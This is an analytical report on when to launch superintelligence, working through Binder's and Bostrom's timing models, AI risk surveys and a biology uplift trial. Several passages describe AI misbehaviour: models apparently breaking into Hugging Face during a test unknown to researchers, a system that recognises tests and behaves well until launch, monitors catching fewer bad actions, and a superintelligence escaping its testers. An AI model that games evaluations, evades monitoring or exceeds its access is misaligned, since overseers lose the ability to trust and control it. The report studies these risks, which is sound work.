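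Some philosophers think even two to one is too generous, because nobody would be around to notice if humanity had died out. Humanity's far longer record before 1945 tightly limits only the estimated risk from natural hazards, which were present all along. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes in *Extinction of the human species* that anything that caused extinction would have to be unprecedented or historically very improbable, which leaves deep uncertainty about how likely it is.

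Smaller disasters are more common, so some researchers extrapolate from them. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law, a curve with a thick tail of extreme values, to the death tolls of past wars. According to *Can a war cause human extinction?*, his curve gives any one war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least eight billion people. Grilo instead combined 111 statistical models of past wars and got a yearly extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion. Such estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve far beyond the largest war on record. A fitted curve also doesn't account for how a war would kill people on remote islands, or for new weapons.

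### Whether AI is raising the hazard

The historical record is even less helpful if AI is changing the danger. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of superintelligence could make bioweapons easier to get, control vast swarms of drones, damage political institutions and people's ability to tell what is true, or raise the stakes between rival powers until a major war breaks out. He thinks a sudden change in mortality around that time would more likely be a rise than a fall, because even good medical discoveries take years to reach patients.

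The best experiment so far is a randomised trial in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions to carry out a series of tasks modelled on making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the laboratory work. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

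Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). That is no evidence of a benefit, but with only nine successes the trial couldn't have detected a moderate one. On partial measures, the people with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A statistical model fitted afterwards to the pooled results gave an estimated improvement of 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The language models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

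These results come from models that were current in mid-2025, and they cover one skill, tested with a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory. Estimating h from them would require knowing how many people want to cause a pandemic, whether AI helps them with the rest of the work, how an outbreak would spread, and what fraction of such outbreaks humanity would never recover from.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the trial's results were known, and 65 of them again afterwards. The median forecaster expected 27% of the people with language models to complete the core tasks, and the virologists expected 40%. Respondents also estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do a trillion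 dollars of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the results. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial found that language models raised success from 5% to 25%. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak then rose to 0.7%. The fivefold increase in the success rate only about doubled their estimate, presumably because they think lack of skill is one obstacle among several.

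In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, the median expert's forecast of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants didn't expect this before 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts would then put the yearly risk at 1.5%. Yet respondents to a later survey by Parry and colleagues still gave a median of 0.3%. The comparison is loose because they were a different group answering a slightly different question, but it is a reason not to treat the 1.5% as a measured effect of AI.

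Even a 1.5% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people implies a much smaller existential risk, because humanity has recovered from many epidemics that were far worse. If 1 in 100 such epidemics were existential, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would increase this part of h from 0.003% to 0.015% a year (own calculation). On the 0.3% baseline, Ord's 0.034% for engineered pandemics would require about 11% of such epidemics to be existential (own calculation). That seems far too high for epidemics of this size in 2028, unless Ord expects the later decades of the century to be much more dangerous, as he may well do.

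Evidence about hacking has the same gaps. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, can measure how far a system gets through a simulated attack, but not how many real attackers would use it or how well real networks would hold up. Real break-ins by AI agents would be stronger evidence that the danger isn't confined to simulations. But to get h from them, researchers would still have to estimate the chance that a cyberattack sets off a war or some other catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. They can't get that estimate by counting incidents, particularly while developers are deploying far more agents and giving them more tasks.

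### How much a rising hazard matters

If the yearly risk h starts at 0.1% and doubles every two years, the best delay in the 20% example falls from 30 years to about 7, and the chance of a good outcome at the best date falls from 96% to 87%. A planner who assumed h would stay at 0.1% and waited would face a 95% chance of catastrophe by year 20. If h doubles every five years instead, the best delay is about 13 years (own calculations).

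The best delay depends on where h levels off, since nobody expects it to double every two years indefinitely. If it stops rising at 0.5%, which it would reach in under five years, the best delay is 14 years, the same as if h had been 0.5% all along. If it stops at 1%, the best delay is 8 years (own calculations). The risk people have already survived can't affect the decision, so the planner needs to estimate how dangerous the world will be around the time of a possible launch.

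There is little evidence for any particular doubling time. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected novices using language models to have a success rate of 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If the danger grew in proportion, it would double about every six years (own calculation). But the same respondents had badly misjudged the original trial, and the experts in the earlier study had expected AI to take years longer to match the virologists than it did, so neither group's forecasts of timing are very reliable.

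Bostrom finds a smaller effect in his model for people now alive. When he doubles the death rate from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20 a year once AGI becomes available, the best pauses become only modestly shorter. The added risk of 1 in 40 a year is larger than any yearly rate in the table, but it only doubles the total hazard because his model already counts ordinary deaths.

### Whether defenders can keep up

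The same advances could also lower h. An attacker needs to find only one weakness in everything a defender has to protect, but defenders usually have more money and can act together at points that every attacker has to pass through. In biology, one such point is the company that makes synthetic DNA to order.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. If such epidemics were the only source of h, those measures would lengthen the best delay in the 20% example by about 11 years, for any small severity share (own calculation).

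The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought that six policies together, including a crisis communications network among the nuclear powers, would halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe. But the median expert gave that network only a 15% chance of being created. A planner who expects governments to adopt such policies can justify a longer wait, but will have waited too long if they don't.

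Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a small difference in speed can determine whether civilisation has any chance of lasting. In one of their examples, the hazard is a technology level multiplied by a safety factor that falls inversely with the square of time. The total hazard is finite if technology grows somewhat more slowly than in proportion to time, and infinite if it grows somewhat faster. This example covers only one pair of curves, but it explains why *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

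It isn't clear whether AI favours attackers or defenders. A tool that finds security flaws lets a software company fix them before release, but many hospitals and factories will keep running old software that nobody updates. Safeguards on the leading companies' models don't prevent misuse of a model that anyone can download and alter, which is why the institute's experts considered a requirement to keep leading models closed. Even if defenders stopped nearly every attack, the existential hazard h could still be high if the rare failures were bad enough.

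### Counting AI twice

Ord's 1 in 6 estimate includes his 1 in 10 for unaligned AI. Much of that AI risk comes from the transition itself, which a timing model already counts in q. Using the whole 1 in 6 gives an h of 0.18% a year and a best delay of about 24 years in the 20% example. Leaving out the 1 in 10 lowers h to about 0.08% a year and lengthens the best delay to about 33 years (own calculations). Counting the transition risk twice therefore overstates the danger of waiting and favours launching early.

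Some AI dangers are easy to assign to either the yearly risk of waiting, h, or the one-time risk of the transition, q. The chance that criminals use existing AI to attack power grids belongs in h, and the chance that a newly launched superintelligence turns on its makers belongs in q.

AI agents that break into a company's network without instructions are harder to classify. The damage they do before any superintelligence exists is part of h. The same behaviour also suggests that a more capable successor might be hard to control, which is a reason to raise the estimate of q. A planner can use one incident to revise both estimates, as long as the same future catastrophe isn't counted in each. Gan's narrow measure of the harm from a pause, which covers only AI already in use, avoids the overlap.

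The tournament's experts and superforecasters nearly agree on the risk of catastrophe once AI is excluded. The AI specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at about 2%. Subtracting those figures from the totals leaves roughly 9% for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters, or 0.12% and 0.09% a year (own calculations, which are rough because medians don't subtract exactly).

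## The risk of the transition and how fast waiting lowers it

Binder's rule also needs q0, the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and s, the rate at which waiting lowers that chance. Published estimates of the danger from AI run from under 0.01% to over 95%, but hardly any are estimates of q0. Some count only extinction, while others include a takeover that leaves people alive but permanently powerless. Most are forecasts of the outcome after whatever safety work people do in the meantime.

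### What the published estimates measure

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median researcher put the chance that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power at 10%, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The 2023 question, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), was about "future AI advances", set no deadline and was not conditional on superintelligence being built. An answer of 10% therefore combines the respondent's views on whether superintelligence will be built, how much safety work will come first, and how dangerous the launch will then be.

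Only a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and Portfolio notes that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers some common objections. In 2023, the median answers to four versions of the extinction question were similar (5% for three and 10% for the other), and 95% of those who began the survey reached the last page. This completion rate is good evidence against bias from people giving up halfway, but we don't know how the people who never started would have answered.

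Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism of how AI Impacts frames the question. Wording matters elsewhere in the survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Who answers also matters. When researchers asked the audience at a public event at Harvard a version of the extinction question, the mean answer was 50.5%.

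The 2022 forecasting tournament's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 are also unconditional. AI specialists gave 12% and superforecasters 2%, counting only events that kill more than a tenth of humanity, so a takeover that killed no one wouldn't count. The tournament's organisers later had AI sceptics and worried experts debate each other at length. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups remain about 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, and one of the best short-term tests they could think of would close about one point of that gap. They differ less about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the worried experts a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Part of their disagreement may therefore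 be about when dangerous AI arrives, though the thousand-year question also covers milder outcomes.

Estimates from prominent individuals cover nearly the whole range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dan Hendrycks at over 80%, Paul Christiano at 46%, Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Yann LeCun at under 0.01%, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Some recent statements define the outcome more precisely. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called 10% for the same outcome "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top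 AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His statement concerns takeover, which need not kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to estimating q0. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they claim that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Like Binder's definition of the starting risk, this claim is conditional on a launch and excludes any future improvement in safety. Many people who give much lower numbers are answering a different question, so the real disagreement may be smaller than it appears.

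Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could engineer a plague that kills everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares designing a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the structure collapse. A superintelligence would be better at this than any biologist, but it would still need laboratories and time for failed experiments. His objection is a good reason to lower estimates of the chance of sudden extinction by plague, but a weaker reason to lower estimates of the chance of takeover, since an AI might gain control by other means. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that the predictions can't be falsified. Her criticism applies to q0 in particular, because no observation short of a launch would refute an estimate of either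 95% or 0.01%.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Supposes a launch? | Includes future safety work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No | Yes |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | 12% | Over a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | No | Yes |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2% | The same | No | Yes |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction within a decade | No | Yes |
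| Hinton, 2026 | About 10% | Extinction within a decade | No | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty | Extinction | Yes | No |
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

### From a forecast to a starting risk

Dividing an unconditional forecast of extinction from AI by the chance that superintelligence is launched gives the risk of a launch. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and weaker AI couldn't cause extinction, a 10% chance that AI causes extinction in that decade implies a 20% risk of extinction from a launch (own calculation).

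Accounting for future safety work requires a larger correction. Suppose the survey's 10% is the risk of a launch in 2042, sixteen years from now. A launch today would then carry a risk of 22% if s is 5% a year until 2042, or 50% if s is 10%. A planner who uses 10% as q0 and then subtracts safety progress counts the same sixteen years of work twice. With s at 10% and the interim hazard h at 0.1%, this error gives a best delay of 23 years instead of 39 (own calculations).

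The value of q also depends on which outcome is counted. Bostrom uses the risk of extinction, or more generally the expected share of humanity that dies at launch, because his paper is about people now alive. He thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If a launch has a 30% chance of ending in takeover, and half of takeovers kill everyone while the rest kill no one, then q is 15% in Bostrom's model and 30% in Binder's (own calculation). Binder's model also counts the takeovers that kill no one, because a humanity that has permanently lost control of its future has not achieved its potential.

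### Why nobody knows the rate of safety progress

Nobody has measured s, because that would take reliable estimates of q at two dates, and none exists for any date. Changes in opinion are a poor substitute. The AI Impacts median rose from 5% to 10% in about a year, which would make s negative if the median measured q. But the mean rose by only about two points, and over the same period respondents changed their estimate of when machines will outdo people at every task from 2047 to 2042. The higher median may only reflect a belief that the danger is closer.

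Comparing each year's AI models with the last year's also mixes two effects, because better safety methods lower the risk from a system of a given ability, while greater ability may raise it. Binder's s is about how safely people could launch a superintelligence, so a company that makes its current model better behaved has shown progress on s only if its methods also work on far more capable systems.

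The evidence from 2026 is hard to interpret for both reasons. OpenAI maintains that its GPT-6 Astra is safer than its earlier models but may also be less transparent, as an analyst notes in Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Lower transparency would make the apparent progress on safety harder to check. If monitors catch 80% of one model's bad actions and 40% of its successor's, the recorded rate of bad behaviour halves even if the two models behave equally badly (own calculation). OpenAI also learned in July that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. That is a reason to raise estimates of q0, since the developer lost control of systems well short of superintelligence, but it doesn't show how fast control is improving or getting worse.

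AI systems that do alignment research could raise s a good deal. But they do best on tasks with a score they can improve, and nobody has a score for whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers. Ten times as many results would lower q ten times as fast only if they dealt with whatever would cause the catastrophe. People would also have to check work done by the kind of system they don't yet trust.

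When a company shelves a finished model after poor alignment tests, it has learned something about that model's risk and shown that tests can stop a release. Estimating s would require knowing how long the company took to fix the problem and whether the fix also worked in stronger models. Without such data, Bostrom calculates delays for rates of progress from 0% to 99% a year, and admits that the extremes may be unrealistic.

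### Risk that waiting can't remove

An exponential fall in q assumes that enough waiting makes a launch almost perfectly safe. But testers can't fully rehearse the launch of a system more capable than they are, and another century of research might not change that. Let f be a floor, the part of the transition risk that no amount of waiting removes. If only the rest shrinks, then

q = f + (q0 − f) × e^(−st)

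The yearly fall in q is now s(q − f) instead of sq. Waiting pays as long as s(q − f)/(1 − q) is larger than h, and solving for q gives a new launch threshold:

q* = (h + sf)/(h + s)

When f is zero, this equals Binder's threshold. The best delay is the time the removable part of the risk takes to fall from q0 − f to q* − f, which is (1/s) × ln((q0 − f)/(q* − f)).

In the earlier example with a 20% starting risk, s at 10% and h at 1%, the threshold was 9.1% and the best delay was about 8 years. A 5% floor raises the threshold to 0.015/0.11, or 13.6%, and shortens the best delay to 5.5 years. The chance of a good outcome at the best date falls from 84.0% to 81.7%. A 10% floor shortens the best delay to 2 years, and a floor of 12% or more reduces it to zero (own calculations).

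When the interim hazard is lower, a floor changes the best date much less and the outcome more. With h at 0.1%, a 5% floor shortens the best delay only from 30 years to 28, but lowers the chance of a good outcome from 96.1% to 91.5% (own calculations). The best delay stays long because much of the initial risk can still be removed, and each year of waiting adds so little risk that removing nearly all of it is worthwhile.

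Someone who thinks safety research can't help at all would set f equal to q0, and under Binder's rule should launch at once. Few such pessimists would accept this conclusion, but they can avoid it by rejecting Binder's other assumption, that the interim hazard never fades. If the hazard does fade, the best choice may be never to launch.

### Two phases of safety work

Binder's constant s makes a year of safety work equally productive whenever it happens. Bostrom drops this assumption in a model with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he doesn't sharply distinguish from superintelligence, is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that moment and deployment on a large scale. During Phase 1, safety researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know which algorithms will matter in the end. In Phase 2 they have the actual system,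 can run it under controlled conditions, and may be able to use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress that fades as researchers use up the easier problems. He divides the pause into four subphases:

- **2a** lasts 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, and removes risk at a rate of 70% a year.
- **2b** lasts one year, at 25% a year.
- **2c** lasts five years, at 5% or 10% a year depending on the scenario.
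- **2d** continues indefinitely at 2% a year.

These percentages are the fraction of the remaining risk that a full year of waiting would remove. A yearly fraction g corresponds to s = −ln(1 − g), so 70% a year gives an s of 120%, and 5% a year gives an s of 5.1%. Bostrom assumed these percentages to illustrate the pattern.

Subphases 2a and 2b together remove 48% of the risk in 1.3 years. At 5% a year, the rate in 2c, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years. By the end of 2c, 40% of the original risk is left. Halving it again in the last subphase would take another 34 years (own calculations), so for practical purposes the risk stops falling there.

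The table gives some of Bostrom's results for scenarios in which progress is 5% a year in both Phase 1 and subphase 2c. He aims to maximise the discounted, quality-adjusted years of life that people now alive can expect, so ordinary deaths count against waiting. In the fourth column, the planner can also shorten Phase 1, by up to its whole length (figures converted to years from now for this report).

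| AGI available by default | Risk of a launch today | Best pause | Best launch date if AGI can be hurried | Best pause if the death rate doubles in Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years from now | 6.6 months |
| Now | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years from now | 1.3 years |
| Now | 80% | 6.3 years | 6.3 years from now | 2.6 years |
| In 5 years | 20% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years from now | 3.6 months |
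| In 5 years | 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years from now | 1.3 years |
| In 5 years | 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years from now | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | 20% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years from now | 3.6 months |
| In 20 years | 50% | 11.1 months | 1.3 years from now | 3.6 months |
| In 20 years | 80% | 1.3 years | 7.2 years from now | 1.1 years |

The same pauses recur because subphases end at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. When safety progress slows down, the launch threshold jumps, and a risk that was too high the day before may become acceptable. The pause lengths therefore depend largely on how long Bostrom made the subphases. If the productive period lasted three years instead of 1.3, many of the best pauses would be longer.

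### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the world should move quickly to AGI and then be ready to slow down once the system is built but not yet deployed. In the results for hurried AGI, for example, if a launch today would carry a risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan is to skip Phase 1 entirely and pause for 1.3 years. If progress in Phase 1 is 10% a year, there is more reason to wait, and the best launch date in the five-year scenario with a 50% risk is 4.1 years from now.

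In the 20-year scenario with a 50% starting risk, launching 1.3 years from now carries a transition risk of 26%. A planner with no reason to hurry would launch about 20 years later, at a risk of 10% (own calculations). Bostrom's planner accepts the extra 16 percentage points because so many people now alive would die during the wait, and because the model discounts later benefits by 3% a year.

Binder instead aims to maximise humanity's chance of a good outcome. The rush lowers that chance from 88% to 74% when h is 0.1%, while both plans give 73% when h is 1%. The length of the final pause also depends on how much is lost with each year of waiting. If AGI were available now at a 20% risk, and safety progress followed the same schedule, Binder's rule would give a pause of 1.3 years at an h of 1%, the same as in Bostrom's results. At an h of 0.1% it would give 33 years, although waiting beyond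 6.3 years adds less than one percentage point to the chance of a good outcome (own calculations).

The death rate during the pause could also fall sharply, which would matter more than the doubling in the table. Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that cuts the yearly death rate to 1 in 1,400 once AGI is available, the same rate he expects after a successful launch. If AGI is available now at a 50% risk, the breakthrough lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, the best pause is 14.9 years, and at an 80% starting risk it is 33.8 years.

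A foreseeable breakthrough could justify waiting even before it happens. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might sensibly put off the launch for 50 years. The added risk of death would be like that of waiting less than ten years today. Five years at the present rate plus 45 at a tenth of it is roughly equivalent to 9.5 years at the present rate (own calculation).

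### Launching on evidence

In all of these models, the planner knows the starting risk. In Bostrom's last model, the planner is uncertain about it and learns from tests. The starting risk may be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner initially considers each equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk on the same schedule as before. Each time the work cuts the remaining risk by another 20%, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

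If AGI is available now, the first test comes after about two months, when safety work has lowered the average risk across the seven possibilities from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the planner's risk estimate to 24%, while a failure raises it to 64%. After a pass, the chance that the system began at 99% risk drops from 14% to 5%. But the planner can barely tell whether it began at 5% or 20%, which now have probabilities of 23% and 20% (own calculations). As Bostrom says, such tests are better at identifying terrible systems than at ranking tolerable ones.

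With tests, the best plan is a policy for when to launch or wait, based on the time elapsed and the test results so far, rather than a fixed date. Bostrom finds it by working backwards from the end of the period, comparing at each step the value of launching with the value of waiting for more safety work and perhaps another test. In the scenario where AGI is available now and 2c progress is 5% a year, the average wait under this policy is 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was 1% and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Without tests, the planner must use the same 3.9-year pause for both.

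In that scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5, lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%, and raises the planner's expected utility by 3.6%. With 2c progress at 10%, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Utility still rises by about 3%, because the planner no longer holds back systems that keep passing. In the scenario with 20 years of progress at 10% before AGI arrives, testing raises utility by only 0.06%, because most of the risk is gone before the first test. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also guide safety work.

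Bostrom's results don't match his description of when the seven risk levels apply, which is at the start of Phase 2. For the scenario with 20 years of progress at 5%, he reports a risk of 9.4% after an untested pause of 1.3 years, but an average risk of 50% at the start of Phase 2 would have fallen only to 26%. The reported figure fits only if the seven levels apply before Phase 1 (own calculation). In scenarios with a long Phase 1, the systems that reach testing are therefore much safer than the description implies.

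A more serious weakness is that the simulation assumes dangerous systems fail tests more often. A system that recognises a test and behaves well until launch would pass however dangerous it was. If the 99% systems passed the first test as often as the 1% systems, a pass would raise the probability that the system is a 99% system from 14% to 20%, whereas in Bostrom's version a pass lowers it to 5% (own calculation). OpenAI's doubts about Astra's transparency matter more here than its claim that the model is safer, because a policy that relies on evidence needs evidence the system can't fake. Bostrom points out that such a policy also needs decision-makers who will act on bad results.

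### The case for slowing earlier

Hurrying through Phase 1 and then pausing makes sense only if the burst of safety progress comes after AGI exists and the developers can stop to use it. Bostrom's argument for the burst is plausible, because researchers can learn things from a real system that they can't learn from theory, and they can't test a fix on something nobody has built. But no one has observed such a burst, and in many cases the pause is worthwhile in his model only because of it. If safety progress stayed at 5% a year and a launch today carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be zero (own calculation, leaving out his allowance for risk aversion). Without the burst, reaching AGI quickly is still the better choice in his model, but there is no reason to pause afterwards.

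The developers may not be able to pause for long. Bostrom says it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. If a launch today carries a 20% risk, hurrying to AGI and then pausing for 1.3 years lowers the risk to 10.5%. If a competitor cuts the pause to three months, the risk at launch is 14.8%. It would be 11.5% if the developers first spent five years in Phase 1, with the risk falling by 5% a year, and then paused for the same three months (own calculations). Someone who doubts that a late pause will be possible therefore has a reason to slow down earlier, while developers still can.

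Keeping a finished system in the laboratory may also be dangerous. In Bostrom's model, q applies only at launch, and an unreleased system can add to the danger only by raising the death rate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release. For a starting risk of 20%, Binder's rule justifies pausing through all of subphase 2b only if the total hazard during the pause is below about 3.4% a year, and it calls for ending the pause after 3.6 months if the hazard is above 4.7% (own calculations). A superintelligence that might escape from its testers could easily push the hazard above that level.

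How much an early year has to lower the risk depends on what the planner values, so two people who agree on every fact about safety research could still disagree about slowing down now. The following figures assume the same 20% risk and that the developers will get their 1.3-year pause. Under Binder's rule, an extra year before AGI is worthwhile if it lowers the risk at a rate s of more than 0.9% when h is 0.1%, or 8.6% when h is 1%. In Bostrom's model for people now alive, s would have to be roughly 30% (own calculation, again without risk aversion).

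*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is evidence of what they prefer, and perhaps of a belief that more time would help, but it doesn't show how much it would help.

The best reply to them is that early safety work may not last, because researchers in Phase 1 might spend years on methods that fail on the system that arrives. Gan's variant allows for both this worry and something like Bostrom's burst, since its safety knowledge goes out of date and its research speeds up as models improve. Even in that variant, an immediate twelve-month pause achieves 94% of the risk reduction of the same pause started about nine months later (own calculation), so a laboratory that doubts it could pause later loses little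 by pausing now.

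## Models that count the lives of people now alive

Bostrom built his two-phase and testing models on a simpler one, in which transition risk falls at a constant rate and the planner picks only a launch date. The mathematics is close to Binder's, but Bostrom maximises the years of life that people now alive can expect, instead of humanity's chance of a good future.

Someone who dies of heart disease may then lose centuries of life, because a superintelligence might have cured the disease and then ageing as well. The yearly risk of waiting is therefore the chance that a living person dies of any cause that year, which he writes as m0. He sets it at 2.5%, mostly from ageing and disease. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average (a global life expectancy of roughly 73, minus a median age of a little over 30, rounded), which corresponds to a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year.

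Deaths from misuse and war belong in m0 too, but the severity share no longer matters, because a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity counts a tenth as much as extinction even if civilisation recovers completely. In a comment under the online version of the paper, Bostrom lists a big nuclear war and a bad engineered pandemic among the costs of waiting. Such disasters add little to the total, however. If a war with a 0.25% yearly chance killed a tenth of humanity, it would add 0.025 percentage points to the 2.5% (own calculation).

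### Launching now or never

Suppose first that the only choice is between launching today and never launching. Without a launch, people have 40 years left on average. A successful launch holds everybody's death rate at about 0.07% a year, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

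(1 − q0) × 1,400 > 40

The chance of success, 1 − q0, has to be above 40/1,400, or 2.9%. The break-even risk is therefore about 97%.

Bostrom also allows for life getting better as well as longer. Let m1 be the yearly death rate after a successful launch, and let v be the value of a year of life after the launch divided by its value before. The condition becomes q0 < 1 − m1/(v × m0). If life is twice as good after the launch, the break-even risk rises to 98.6%. If a successful launch adds only 20 years of life, the break-even risk falls to 33%, or to 67% if all the years after the launch are also twice as good.

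Launching at a 97% risk may be unwise even for somebody who cares only about life expectancy, because launching later may give more expected years than launching now or never launching. At a 95% risk, launching today gives 70 expected years, compared with 40 for never launching. But if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, waiting 15.5 years before launching gives about 787 (own calculation).

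The calculation also doesn't address whether people should take such a gamble. At a 95% risk, everyone loses their remaining 40 years in 19 cases out of 20, and the average remaining lifespan rises only because people live for 1,400 years in the other case. The calculation further assumes that everyone is rejuvenated immediately after a successful launch. Any delay or unequal access would lower the 1,400-year figure.

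### The best date

If the launch comes after t years, people can expect some ordinary life first, and then a chance of a much longer one:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t))/m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − q)/m1

The first term is the expected years of life before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m1 years that a survivor can then expect to live.

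Waiting a little longer adds some ordinary life and makes the launch safer, but some people die who would have benefited from it. The gains equal the loss when

1 + sq/m1 = m0(1 − q)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in q gives the launch threshold:

q* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s)

The best delay is again (1/s) × ln(q0/q*).

If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is 10.5% and the threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. The starting risk is 2.68 times the threshold, so the risk takes ln(2.68)/0.105, or 9.4 years, to fall to it.

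If misuse and war added one percentage point to yearly mortality, m0 would be 3.5%, the threshold would rise to 24.4%, and the best delay would fall to 6.8 years. If they added a tenth of a percentage point, the best delay would fall only to 9.1 years (own calculations). Binder's rule is far more sensitive to these dangers because it counts only them. From the same starting point, it gives a delay of 38 years if h is 0.1% and 17 years if h is 1% (own calculations).

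As life after success gets longer, m1 shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches m0/(m0 + s), which is Binder's threshold with the death rate in place of h. In the 50% example, the best delay is 19.5 years if success gives people 60 years of life, 12.3 years if it gives 140, 9.4 if it gives 1,400, and 9.1 if life after success has no limit (own calculations). The best date is therefore almost the same whether people would live for 1,000 years or 10,000.

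How long to wait depends heavily on the goal. With h at 0.1%, waiting 9.4 years gives people now alive an expected 910 years of life each and humanity an 81% chance of a good outcome in Binder's sense. Waiting 38 years raises that chance to 95% but lowers the expected years to about 560, because most people now alive would die before the launch (own calculations).

### The trouble with a constant death rate

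The paper also gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the people alive, less than a third of the model's 2.5% (own calculation). Both figures can be right, because most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old. A constant 2.5% a year gives the correct average lifespan but moves many of those deaths into the next few years. In the model, 21% of people now alive die within 9.4 years.

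Suppose instead that people's death rate starts at 0.75% a year and rises by a factor of 1.037 each year. The average remaining life is still 40 years, but only about 8% of people die in the first 9.4 years. The formula for the threshold stays the same, except that m0 is the death rate at the time of the launch. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is then 15 years instead of 9.4. With an initial risk of 20%, it is more than 8 years instead of the 8 months in Bostrom's table (own calculations).

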